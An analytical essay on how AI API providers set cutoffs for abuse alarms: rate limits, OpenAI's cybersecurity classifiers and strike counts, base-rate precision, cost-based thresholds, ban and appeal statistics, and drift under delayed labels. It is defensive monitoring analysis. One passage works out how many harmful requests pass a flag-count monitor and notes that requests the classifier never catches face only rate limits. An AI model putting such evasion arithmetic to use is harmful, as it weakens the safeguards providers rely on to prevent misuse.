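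A customer's own spending cap is the simplest case. Someone who sets a hard limit of $200 a month wants to spend no more than that, and the limit achieves this, apart from a small overshoot caused by enforcement delays, even if the customer chose the amount by looking at old bills. The same budget can also be used to help detect a stolen API key. In its account security advice, OpenAI suggests setting spending alerts at, for example, 90 and 95 percent of a monthly budget. An alert at 90 percent shows only that this much of the budget has been spent. A customer who takes it as a sign that somebody has stolen their key is relying on an assumption about their normal spending.

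A limit set by server capacity is also a pure cap for any one account, but the provider's goal is usually to keep the servers from being overloaded, and whether the limit does that may depend on traffic. Suppose the servers can handle 100,000 requests a minute and the provider has 10,000 customers, each limited to 60 requests a minute. If all the customers used their full allowance at once, 600,000 requests would arrive. The provider assumes they won't, as an airline does when it overbooks a flight, and it can only support that assumption with data on how customers behave. It wouldn't need the assumption if it had capacity for all 600,000 requests.

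A provider that sets a limit at the 99th percentile is likely to claim that the limit bounds each account's usage and that it will affect about 1 percent of accounts. The first claim is certain, while the second is learned and has some support from past traffic. The provider may also claim that the limit catches abuse, but a percentile of ordinary use doesn't support that at all. Calling a cutoff "data-driven" can therefore make it sound better supported than it is.

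A baseline that updates itself provides a much weaker cap on use. Suppose an alarm suspends any account that sends more than twice as many requests as it did the day before. An account that starts at 1,000 requests a day can double its traffic every day and reach about a million on the tenth day without setting off the alarm. The rule limits growth but not total use, so the provider needs a separate rate limit to set a fixed ceiling. Whether the alarm goes off depends on each customer's history as well as on the provider's original choice of "twice".

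OpenAI may compare an account's activity with its own recent use. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists sudden spikes in activity among the reasons for an alert, along with logins from unexpected places. A spike has to be measured against some baseline, and the account's recent use is the most likely one, but this is an inference.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

So far the score has been a simple count of requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an alarm whose score comes from automated judgements about what customers are doing. The alarm covers API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. It rates GPT-5.6 Cyber High and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. OpenAI monitors traffic to these models for suspicious activity and may temporarily revoke a customer's access if the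 activity exceeds "defined thresholds". The customer's requests then return an error.

Who loses access depends on the safety identifier, the customer's label for each end user. If the customer hasn't set up identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. If each end user has a unique one, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask support to restore access "before the 7-day period ends". OpenAI mentions seven days only in that line, which suggests that a suspension normally lasts a week. (The seven days in OpenAI's biology and chemistry checks for GPT-5 are different, as they run from a warning to the loss of access.)

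Customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and outputs, get the same treatment plus a check on individual requests. OpenAI may refuse a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI doesn't explain the extra check, but it probably exists because reviewers can't go back to unstored text, so the system has to act while the text is still available.

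OpenAI does not disclose these cutoffs, what it counts, over what period, or whether it fitted them to past traffic. It says that it is still calibrating the systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research, so it probably adjusts something in response to results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives more detail about a related system, the safeguards for a model that powers Codex, the company's coding tool. In Codex, a fast classifier first decides whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the text is harmful, or risky enough to restrict despite having legitimate uses. These details may not apply to the API, because OpenAI notes that its safeguards there differ from those in Codex, where the monitors have sometimes sent legitimate users' requests to a weaker model.

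The fast classifier has a documented fitted cutoff. OpenAI ran the classifier on prompts and outputs that represent production traffic, with synthetic labels for which ones concerned cybersecurity. It chose a target of at least 90 percent for recall, the share of cybersecurity content that the classifier picks out, and fitted the cutoff to meet it. With 1,000 labelled examples of such content, at least 900 would have to score above the cutoff. Recall may change on later traffic because it depends on the prompts the classifier receives.

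OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. Its recall was 77.8 percent on user prompts and 88.8 percent on model responses. Its precision was 37.1 percent on prompts and 24.1 percent on responses, so about three in four of the responses it flagged were false positives. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content. These figures would presumably differ on ordinary traffic, which is mostly easier to judge and contains much less abuse.

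How OpenAI gets from flagged requests to a suspended account is less clear. The Codex system card says that OpenAI tracks each account's total risk over time through "strikes" and expert review. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, accounts that reach "defined cyber-risk thresholds" may go to automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI gave the most specific description in a June 2026 help article. A high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems flagged as risky could lead to extra checks on every request from the account, and new risky activity could extend the period of checks. By the end of July the article, now titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer included that explanation. Together, these descriptions suggest that OpenAI compares a count or running total of recent flagged requests with a cutoff, but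 it could instead weight requests by severity or use the share of requests flagged.

If the API checks count flags, large customers are at a disadvantage. Suppose an organisation's application has 50,000 end users who send 10 million legitimate requests a month, and the classifier wrongly flags one request in 10,000. The organisation would collect 1,000 false flags a month, an average of 0.02 per user. A cutoff of 20 flags a month would suspend the organisation if OpenAI counted its users' flags together, but would almost never affect a user if OpenAI counted each user's flags separately.

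The safety identifier, which the customer controls, therefore affects both what the alarm measures and who gets suspended. OpenAI tells customers to hash a username or email address, which turns it into a code that hides the person's identity, and to send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. A visitor who starts a new session may appear as a new user with no flags. Identifiers don't carry over automatically from one OpenAI API to another, so the customer has to send the same one to each. OpenAI's *Safety* shows that a customer can look up a safety case through the API and see whether OpenAI issued a warning or a deactivation.

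An alarm that counts flags from a classifier is less transparent than a plain rate limit. Even if OpenAI published a cutoff of 20 flagged requests a week, customers couldn't tell in advance which requests would count towards the 20. An update to the classifier can also change the cutoff's effect while the number stays the same. Suppose a security firm sends 10,000 legitimate requests a week, and an update raises the rate of wrong flags from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The expected number of flags rises from 10 to 20, and if the flags are independent, the chance of exceeding 20 in a given week rises from about 0.2 percent to 44 percent. Updates can be much larger. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models.

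The rule still caps only flagged requests. Suppose a provider automatically suspends users at k flags and the classifier catches a share p of harmful requests. A user can then expect to send about k/p harmful requests before losing access. With k = 20, that is 25 requests if the classifier catches 80 percent of them and 200 if it catches 10 percent. If a user finds a way to write requests that the classifier never catches, only the ordinary rate limit applies to them.

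## Where to set the cutoff when abuse is rare

If abuse is rare, most of the accounts an alarm flags can be legitimate even when it flags only 1 percent of legitimate accounts, because that 1 percent can far outnumber all the abusive accounts. To choose a cutoff, a provider therefore needs to know how likely a flagged account is to be abusive, and how much harm is done by flagging a legitimate account or missing an abusive one.

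### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of abusive accounts that the alarm flags) and f the false-alarm rate. Out of all accounts, a share bd are abusive and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f are legitimate and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given abuse into the probability of abuse given an alarm.

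Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and its alarm flags 90 percent of the abusive accounts and 1 percent of the rest. The alarm flags 90 abusive accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones, so its precision is 90/10,089, or about 0.9 percent. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each flagged account, checking them all would take about 2,500 hours.

Even if the alarm caught all 100 abusive accounts, precision would still be only 1 percent. To reach 50 percent precision at the original detection rate, the alarm could flag at most 90 of the 999,900 legitimate accounts, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 percent, or one account in 11,000.

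Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this calculation to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. He also expected the one person in charge of security to start ignoring the alarms well before there were too many to investigate. He based this on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments for intrusion detection.

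If the provider tests the same alarm on 1,000 abusive and 1,000 legitimate accounts, it will flag about 900 of the first group and 10 of the second, for a precision of 98.9 percent. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before, and only the share of abusive accounts differs. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic unless both contain the same share of abuse. Providers usually don't know that share for live traffic, because they only see the abuse they find. If 1,000 of the million accounts were abusive instead of 100, precision would be 8.3 percent.

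The rates also have to refer to the same period. An alarm that wrongly flags 0.009 percent of legitimate accounts per day would flag about 3 percent of them over a year if each day's errors were independent.

A provider can raise precision by requiring a second piece of evidence. Suppose it runs a second check, with the same error rates as the first, on only the 10,089 flagged accounts. This would leave 81 abusive accounts and about 100 legitimate ones, a precision of 45 percent. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier misclassifies a security firm's work as an attack, another probably will too. Waiting for further alarms from the same account is a similar approach with the same weakness. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative both to acting on every signal and to ignoring them all.

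### The cost of each kind of error

If missing an abusive account does far more damage than bothering a legitimate one, a provider may reasonably accept a precision below 50 percent and act on accounts that are probably legitimate.

Let p be the probability that a particular account is abusive, given everything the provider knows about it. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against a legitimate account (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of leaving an abusive one alone (a false negative). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

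p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful suspension costs $200 and a missed abuser costs $1,800, the provider should suspend accounts whose probability of abuse is above 10 percent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, generalizes this rule to cases where correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. He notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate.

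In his example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2 percent. To maximize its expected return, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40 percent, a $100 payment above about 15 percent and a $1,000 payment above about 4 percent. The best cutoff therefore depends on how much is at stake. For an AI provider, the equivalent might be a lower cutoff for accounts with access to a more dangerous model.

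The rule applies to each account separately. It's easy to confuse p, the probability that a given account is abusive, with the alarm's precision, which is the average of p over all flagged accounts. Suppose an alarm flags 100 accounts, 50 with an 18 percent probability of abuse and 50 with a 2 percent probability. Its precision is 10 percent, which is above a cost-based cutoff of 9 percent, but the provider should act on only the 50 accounts with an 18 percent probability.

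### Calibrated probabilities

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among accounts with an estimated 10 percent probability of abuse, about 10 percent are abusive. A count of 20 flagged requests is not a probability. A classifier's output between 0 and 1 may also be uncalibrated, often because the developer trained the classifier on data with far more abuse than live traffic contains.

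Elkan derives a correction for this case. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are p/(1 − p). If the base rate was b in the training data and is b′ in live traffic, then

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and legitimate accounts, and it gives one account a 99 percent probability of abuse. If only one account in 10,000 is abusive in live traffic, the probability corrected for that base rate is about 1 percent. A provider that suspended every account with an uncorrected probability above 10 percent would suspend many legitimate accounts. The correction assumes that abusive and legitimate accounts each still behave as they did in the training data, and it requires the provider to know the base rate in live traffic.

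A provider doesn't need probabilities if it searches the labelled accounts, as described earlier, for the cutoff with the lowest total cost. This is reasonable if the score ranks accounts well, which some classifiers do even when their probabilities are poor. But the resulting cutoff depends on the share of abuse among the labelled accounts. If that share is higher than in live traffic, the provider has to give the legitimate accounts more weight, or the cutoff will be too low.

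Checking calibration is hard when the probabilities are small. If staff review 300 accounts, each with an estimated 1 percent probability of abuse, and find three abusive ones, the observed rate matches the estimate, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

### Rare catastrophes

A bank can estimate C_FN for card fraud from its past losses. A provider worried about someone using its model to help build a biological weapon has no such record, and most abusive accounts would never lead to a disaster. The rule depends on the expected harm from missing an abusive account, which is the probability that missing it leads to a disaster multiplied by the harm the disaster would do.

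Suppose a wrongful suspension costs $1,000 and the disaster would cost $10 billion. If one missed account in a million leads to disaster, C_FN is $10,000 and the provider should suspend accounts with more than about a 9 percent probability of abuse. If the figure is one in a thousand, C_FN is $10 million and the cutoff is about 0.01 percent. With one abusive account in 10,000, the second cutoff would have the provider suspend every account it knew nothing about. Reasonable people could hold either estimate, and past traffic can't settle which is right. (The $10 billion is also a guess, and some people would object to putting a price on the deaths at all.)

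A provider can still put a number on the disaster's harm and calculate a cutoff from it, but the cutoff then rests largely on an assumption, even if the probabilities come from data. It makes more sense to use responses to suspected abuse that do little harm to legitimate customers, such as refusing one answer instead of closing the account. When C_FP, the harm from a false positive, is very small, providers with very different beliefs about the disaster will reach the same decision.

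### The number of cases staff can review

The number of cases that staff can examine often determines the cutoff. Card-fraud investigators, for example, can contact only so many cardholders a day, so they commonly start with the most suspicious payments. If an API provider's staff can review K accounts a week, the provider ranks all accounts by score and sends the top K for review. The cutoff is the lowest score among those K accounts.

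A cutoff chosen like this depends on the size of the review staff as well as on the traffic. Suppose the provider with 100 abusive accounts can review 500 accounts a week. Even a perfect ranking would give a precision of only 20 percent. If the number of abusive accounts rose to 1,000, reviewers would miss at least half of them that week, although precision could reach 100 percent. If the customer base doubled but the staff didn't grow, the cutoff would rise, and an account that used to be reviewed might no longer be, even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

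*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike set a cutoff in this way to detect product abuse, meaning misuse of its own security platform. For example, somebody might steal a customer's login and use it to switch off the customer's defences. CrowdStrike's existing alerts came from hand-written rules and produced many false alarms. The new system gives each event a risk score, and the company set the cutoff so that, on past data, investigators would receive fewer cases a month than they did from the rules.

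| | New system | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Known past cases caught, out of 28 | 39% | 4% |
| Live alerts reviewed over five months | 173 | 1,925 |
| Real abuse among those alerts | 23 | 71 |
| Live precision | 13.3% | 3.7% |

Investigators found one real case for every 7.5 alerts they reviewed from the new system, compared with one for every 27 from the old rules. The old rules' severe alerts had missed 19 of the 23 cases. The new system's precision of 13 percent would be far too low for an alarm that suspends accounts automatically, but it is useful for one used only to choose what a person reviews next.

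The live precision is better evidence than the result on past cases, because Drew and colleagues tuned the system on the same data they used for the historical test. Still, investigators reviewed a different proportion of the alerts from each system, so the reviewed alerts may not be representative. The live trial also doesn't show how much abuse both systems missed. It could be a lot, since the new system missed 17 of the 28 known cases in the historical test. An early stage of the system, which filters out normal events, would have had to pass on about 20 percent of events to keep all the known cases. When it passed on 2.5 percent of events, it kept about 40 percent of the known cases.

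The cutoff also produced a different volume from the one it was fitted to. On past data, the new system sent 30 percent fewer alerts than the rules, but in the live trial it sent 58 percent fewer. (The number of alerts from the rules may have changed too.)

A provider can use the cost rule to check whether it has enough reviewers. Suppose a review costs $20 and finding an abusive account saves $2,000. Reviewing an account is worthwhile if its probability of abuse is above 1 percent. If staff run out of time when they reach accounts at 5 percent, the next review would cost $20 and save $100 on average, so the provider should hire more reviewers. A provider that does not is choosing to accept more abuse, although nobody could tell that from the cutoff.

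Language models may also make reviews faster. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of cases often overwhelms reviewers and describes language models that summarise the evidence for them. If the summaries halved the time per case, the same staff could review twice as many accounts. However, a summary that leaves out an innocent explanation could lead the reviewer to confirm a false alarm.

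### Different cutoffs for different responses

Providers have options other than suspending an account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination among its responses. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any past violations when choosing a response, which fits the cost rule fairly well because more past violations make abuse more likely and greater severity makes it more harmful to miss.

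Responses differ in how much they harm legitimate customers and how much abuse they prevent, so each needs its own cutoff. In the invented example in the table, human review costs the provider $100 per account, and reviewers suspend every abusive account they review and no others.

| Response | Cost if the account is legitimate | Net saving if it is abusive | Best choice when the probability of abuse is |
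|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Below 1.0% |
| Warning | $1 | $100 | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| Slower service | $5 | $300 | 2.0% to 4.8% |
| Weaker model | $20 | $600 | 4.8% to 6.8% |
| Human review | $100 | $1,700 | 6.8% to 90% |
| Immediate suspension | $1,000 | $1,800 | Above 90% |

A provider should move from one response to the next when the probability of abuse exceeds the extra cost divided by the sum of the extra cost and the extra saving. Immediate suspension costs a legitimate customer $900 more than a review does and saves only $100 more if the account is abusive, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of abuse is above 900/(900 + 100), or 90 percent.

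The ranges depend on the assumptions. If no reviewers were available, the provider should switch users to a weaker model up to a 45 percent probability of abuse and suspend them above that. If an abusive account did $800 of harm while awaiting review, review would be the best choice only between about 21 and 50 percent. With a single cutoff for all actions, the provider would either suspend users on weak evidence or fail to warn users it strongly suspects.

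Two incidents at OpenAI show how the harm from an error depends on whether the provider refuses requests or suspends accounts. On the night of 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly refused requests to Codex with 429 errors for a little over two hours. Customers could resume work once OpenAI fixed the problem. On 5 June, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), OpenAI found that it had wrongly suspended some users' accounts. It had to restore access and then sort out the effects on subscriptions and credits. OpenAI did not say what caused the suspensions, so they may have had nothing to do with a badly chosen cutoff.

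Wrongful suspensions can be even more disruptive for a business. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American payments company, on 18 April 2026. Staff lost access to their conversation histories and the tools they had connected to Claude. Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised more than 15 hours after Belo's technology chief complained publicly. In its original notice, Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" that violated its policy. This suggests that Anthropic may compare some count with a cutoff, but it doesn't show what the signals were or how many it took to trigger a suspension. If Anthropic had sent the case to a reviewer first, it might have avoided the mistake, though the review would have caused some delay.

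### Published figures on bans and appeals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The earliest figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025), those for the first half of 2025 from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the latest from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. The appeal figures for that period are as relayed by the campaign site No AI Lockout in *Public Data. Public Sources*.

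| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals | Overturned as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

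Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. It may have had more users, looked for more kinds of violation, used less accurate alarms or granted appeals more readily.

The 0.37 percent from the last column is, at best, the share of bans that were mistaken, which is one minus the precision. The false-alarm rate would instead divide mistaken bans by the number of legitimate accounts, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If it had 100 million legitimate accounts and the 42,000 overturned bans were its only mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be 0.042 percent.

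Even that share is very uncertain, because in the first half of 2026 the owners of about 96.5 percent of banned accounts didn't appeal. Some knew they had broken the rules, but others may have given up or switched to a competitor. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. If one in five wrongly banned users appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, there would be 210,000 mistaken bans, or 1.8 percent of all bans.

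Appeals can also go wrong. In November 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported complaints from ChatGPT users about sudden bans (*Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения*). One user said that OpenAI had automatically rejected two appeals, one of them in about a minute. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these bans were mistaken. But if a provider decides appeals with the same automated system that imposed the bans, a rejected appeal is very weak evidence that the ban was correct.

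Some corrections never appear as successful appeals. When a provider discovers its own mistake and restores a group of accounts, as OpenAI did in June, it may not count them as overturned. An appeal can even fail because of the timing. In the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply to one user suggests that OpenAI may have processed his appeal before it rolled out the wider fix. (The reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, which is probably a slip for 5 June.)

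Anthropic's totals also combine bans for different reasons. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. A ban based on location may not involve a usage alarm. The 2025 pages mention only the usage policy, while the 2026 pages add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so the later totals may cover more kinds of ban. Appeals can also run over from one period into the next.

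OpenAI publishes no equivalent series. Its *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but no overall count of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also has to report on content moderation under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, that report covers ChatGPT and a few other services within the EU, not the API. The report also classifies warnings as suspensions, so adding up the suspensions would overstate how many people lost access.

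Users of online platforms in the EU have won about 30 percent of 165 million appeals against moderation decisions, according to the European Commission. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. Most of those platforms deal with posts as well as accounts, and the success rate depends heavily on who appeals and how strictly the platform judges appeals.

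A provider could measure its mistakes much better by having people who don't know the alarm's score review a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. If 20 of 1,000 sampled bans were mistaken, the provider could say with 95 percent confidence that about 1.2 to 3.1 percent of all its bans were mistaken. It could then estimate the false-alarm rate by multiplying that share by the total number of bans and dividing by the number of legitimate accounts.

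## What happens when traffic changes

An alarm's error rates depend on the traffic it monitors. A distribution shift is a difference between the traffic a provider fitted its cutoff to and the traffic it now applies that cutoff to.

Coding agents have caused such a shift. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program that uses an AI model to write, run and correct code. One instruction from a developer can lead to a long series of requests, which the agent can keep sending after the developer has gone home.

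### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a software firm gives its staff coding agents, and its legitimate traffic rises from 2,000 requests a day to 20,000. The firm may now exceed a cutoff that was far above its earlier traffic. If many customers' traffic grows this way, the false-alarm rate rises, while the detection rate stays the same as long as abusive accounts behave as before.

The share of abuse can also change, for instance after criminals steal a large batch of API keys. If the number of abusive accounts in the earlier example rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 in a million, precision rises from 0.9 to 8.3 percent, although neither error rate changes. The alarm now flags 10,890 accounts instead of 10,089, an increase of only 8 percent, which a provider could easily attribute to a busy week.

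Finally, what a behaviour indicates can change. Requests at every hour of the day and night may once have suggested that several people were sharing or reselling access to an account, but now they may come from a developer with an agent running overnight. Suppose 100 accounts show this pattern and 60 of them are resold. If 1,000 accounts show it a year later and still only 60 are resold, the probability that such an account is resold has fallen from 60 to 6 percent. Moving the cutoff won't fix this, because both groups are active around the clock, so the provider needs a different score.

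*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) cites the standard version of this distinction. If X is what the provider observes about an account and Y is whether the account is abusive, a change can affect P(X), the distribution of observed behaviour; P(Y), the base rate of abuse; or P(Y | X), the probability of abuse given the behaviour. In practice these changes overlap, as when the overnight pattern changed its meaning because legitimate use changed. The hardest case for a provider is when only P(Y | X) changes, for example if resellers replace developers one for one and the traffic looks exactly the same.

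### The effect of a doubling

Suppose legitimate accounts' usage follows a log-normal distribution, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and the provider sets its cutoff at the 99th percentile. Every account then multiplies its usage by m. This adds ln m to every logarithm, so the share of accounts above the old cutoff becomes

1 − Φ(2.326 − (ln m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean, and 2.326 is the value of z for the 99th percentile.

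If every account doubles its usage (m = 2) and σ = 1, this gives 1 − Φ(1.633), or about 5.1 percent. A provider with 100,000 legitimate accounts would flag about 5,100 of them instead of 1,000.

The result depends a lot on σ. A doubling raises the share to about 17 percent with σ = 0.5, but to only 2.4 percent with σ = 2. When accounts differ more from each other, the 99th percentile is much further above the median (about 105 times the median with σ = 2, but only about three times when σ = 0.5), so usage can grow more before it reaches the cutoff.

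Growth is rarely this even. Suppose one account in ten adopts a coding agent and multiplies its usage by ten, while the others' usage stays the same. If the adopters are otherwise typical, average usage rises by 90 percent. The alarm now flags 49 percent of the adopters and 1 percent of everyone else, or 5.8 percent overall. That overall rate is about the same as with even growth, so a provider that looks only at it would miss that nearly half the customers with agents are at risk of suspension.

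When usage falls, the alarm flags fewer legitimate accounts. If everyone's usage halves, it flags only 0.13 percent of them. The provider could then lower the cutoff to catch more abuse, but it may not realise this because users are unlikely to complain that a cutoff is too high.

### Late and missing labels

A provider would notice a rise in false alarms quickly if it learned at once which flagged accounts were legitimate. In fraud detection, confirmed labels (fraudulent or legitimate) often take days or longer to arrive. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a bank using a working detection system had blocked only 1 percent of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud on each card, and 30 percent within a day. Blocking a large majority took a week to ten days. Labels take much longer in consumer credit, because a lender may not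 know whether a loan was good until it matures. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts that delay at 12 to 36 months.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that cardholders have a limited time to dispute a payment, so the bank knows when it can stop waiting for disputes. AI providers have something similar for stolen API keys, because the owner will probably notice the bill, but they have nothing like it for most other misuse. A company whose network has been attacked usually can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which account the requests came from. The absence of reports is therefore only weak evidence that an account is legitimate.

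Labels also come mainly from accounts that an alarm has already flagged. Suppose an alarm catches 90 of 100 abusive accounts, and then 200 more appear whose scores are all below the cutoff. The reviewers still find 90 abusive accounts among the flagged ones, with the same precision as before, so they can't tell from their results that the detection rate has fallen from 90 to 30 percent.

When a provider suspends an API account in response to an alarm, it also loses the chance to see what the account would have done next. Prati and de Faria describe a similar problem in credit decisions, where a lender finds out who repays only among the applicants it accepts.

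Rate limits hide demand in a similar way. Suppose a provider enforces 60 requests a minute and recalculates the limit from the requests it let through. With a small burst capacity, no account can record much more than 60 in its busiest minute, so the new 99th percentile can't be much more than 60 either, even if customers now want to send 120. The provider has to count refused requests to see the extra demand, but many programs resend a refused request several times, so counting every attempt overstates it.

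### Evidence from card fraud

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) tested how much late and selective labels matter. They replayed, day by day, more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2 percent of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, starting with the riskiest, and that the labels for all other payments arrived a week later.

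The system could therefore learn from the investigators' findings, which were recent but covered only suspicious cards, and from the delayed labels, which covered every payment but were at least a week old. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on 15 days of findings and another on eight days of delayed labels, then averaged the two probabilities of fraud. For comparison, they also trained a single classifier on both kinds of label.

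The averaged classifiers produced more precise alerts than the mixed one on both datasets. In the mixed version, the delayed labels greatly outnumbered the investigators' findings, so the findings had little influence. Even a classifier trained on the findings alone gave more precise alerts than the mixed one, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk, presumably because it was trained almost entirely on suspicious cards.

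Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also created sudden shifts by joining payments from two non-consecutive months, using ten different pairs of months. After the shift, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7 percent for the averaged classifiers and by 12.5 percent for a classifier that used only delayed labels. These are relative falls, so a share of 40 percent would drop to about 37 or 35 percent. Both systems were still updating every day, so a cutoff that nobody refits could do considerably worse.

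Precision also rose and fell with the base rate, as its formula implies. It peaked in February 2015, when the data contained the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, when the data contained the fewest. Someone judging the system by precision alone might have concluded that it improved over the winter.

Importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for selective labels, made alerts less precise here. The method gives more weight to the kinds of case that investigators rarely check. But the chance that investigators checked a payment was so closely tied to its estimated risk that the method gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The correction worked when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead picked payments at random from those above €500. It can therefore help when the selection depends on something simple and known, but an alarm doesn't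 select accounts that way.

Prati and de Faria's paper updates how this work handles measurement. While a label is pending, their method counts the case using the classifier's probability. Suppose an alarm flags 100 accounts, and staff have reviewed 40 and found ten abusive. If the classifier gives the other 60 an average probability of 30 percent, the provider counts them as 18 abusive accounts, for a total of 28 and an estimated precision of 28 percent.

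The estimate can mislead because it relies on the classifier that the provider is trying to check. If a shift has lowered the true share to 10 percent among the 60, actual precision is 16 percent, and the provider won't know until the labels arrive. Prati and de Faria show that the bias of the interim estimate depends on how badly calibrated the probabilities are. They tested the correction on synthetic data and four real datasets. In some of the real settings, it recovered the detection rate but only partly corrected precision and the false-alarm rate.

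Researchers had more success in telling kinds of shift apart. Precision and overall accuracy change whenever the base rate does, so a monitor that tracks either may report a problem when the classifier works as well as before. Prati and de Faria instead keep a record for each class and monitor the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. When only the base rate changed, their monitor raised no excess false alarms, while monitors based on the overall error rate did. It still needs labels for both classes, and a provider has very few for abusive accounts.

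According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a 2025 study by Lebichot and colleagues showed on Mastercard data that it is feasible to estimate, before the labels arrive, how far a fraud detector has degraded. But the method works month by month, which is probably too slow for an alarm that suspends accounts every day, and it gives no measure of how reliable its estimates are.

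None of these results comes from an AI provider. I expect late and selective labels to be at least as bad a problem for AI providers, because a disputed payment gives a much clearer label than a suspicious conversation with a model.

### Shorter windows, drift tests and separate baselines

The simplest remedy is to fit the cutoff to more recent data. Suppose every account's usage doubles every ten weeks, with σ = 1, and the provider aims to flag 1 percent of accounts. If it pools the past 26 weeks of data, it will flag about 4.4 percent of accounts at the time of refitting, compared with about 1.4 percent if it pools only the past four weeks.

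But a short window contains fewer confirmed cases of abuse. A provider that confirms 40 abusive accounts a year has about three from the past month. If its alarm missed one of the three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1 to 91 percent, which is too wide to help choose a cutoff. One compromise is to estimate legitimate behavior from recent traffic and abusive behavior from a longer period, although the older abuse may not resemble current abuse.

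Late labels limit what a shorter window can achieve. If labels take 30 days and usage doubles every ten weeks, usage has already grown by about 35 percent since the newest labelled data. How much this matters depends on the delay relative to the speed of the shift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes as an open question how this ratio affects systems that learn from a stream of data.

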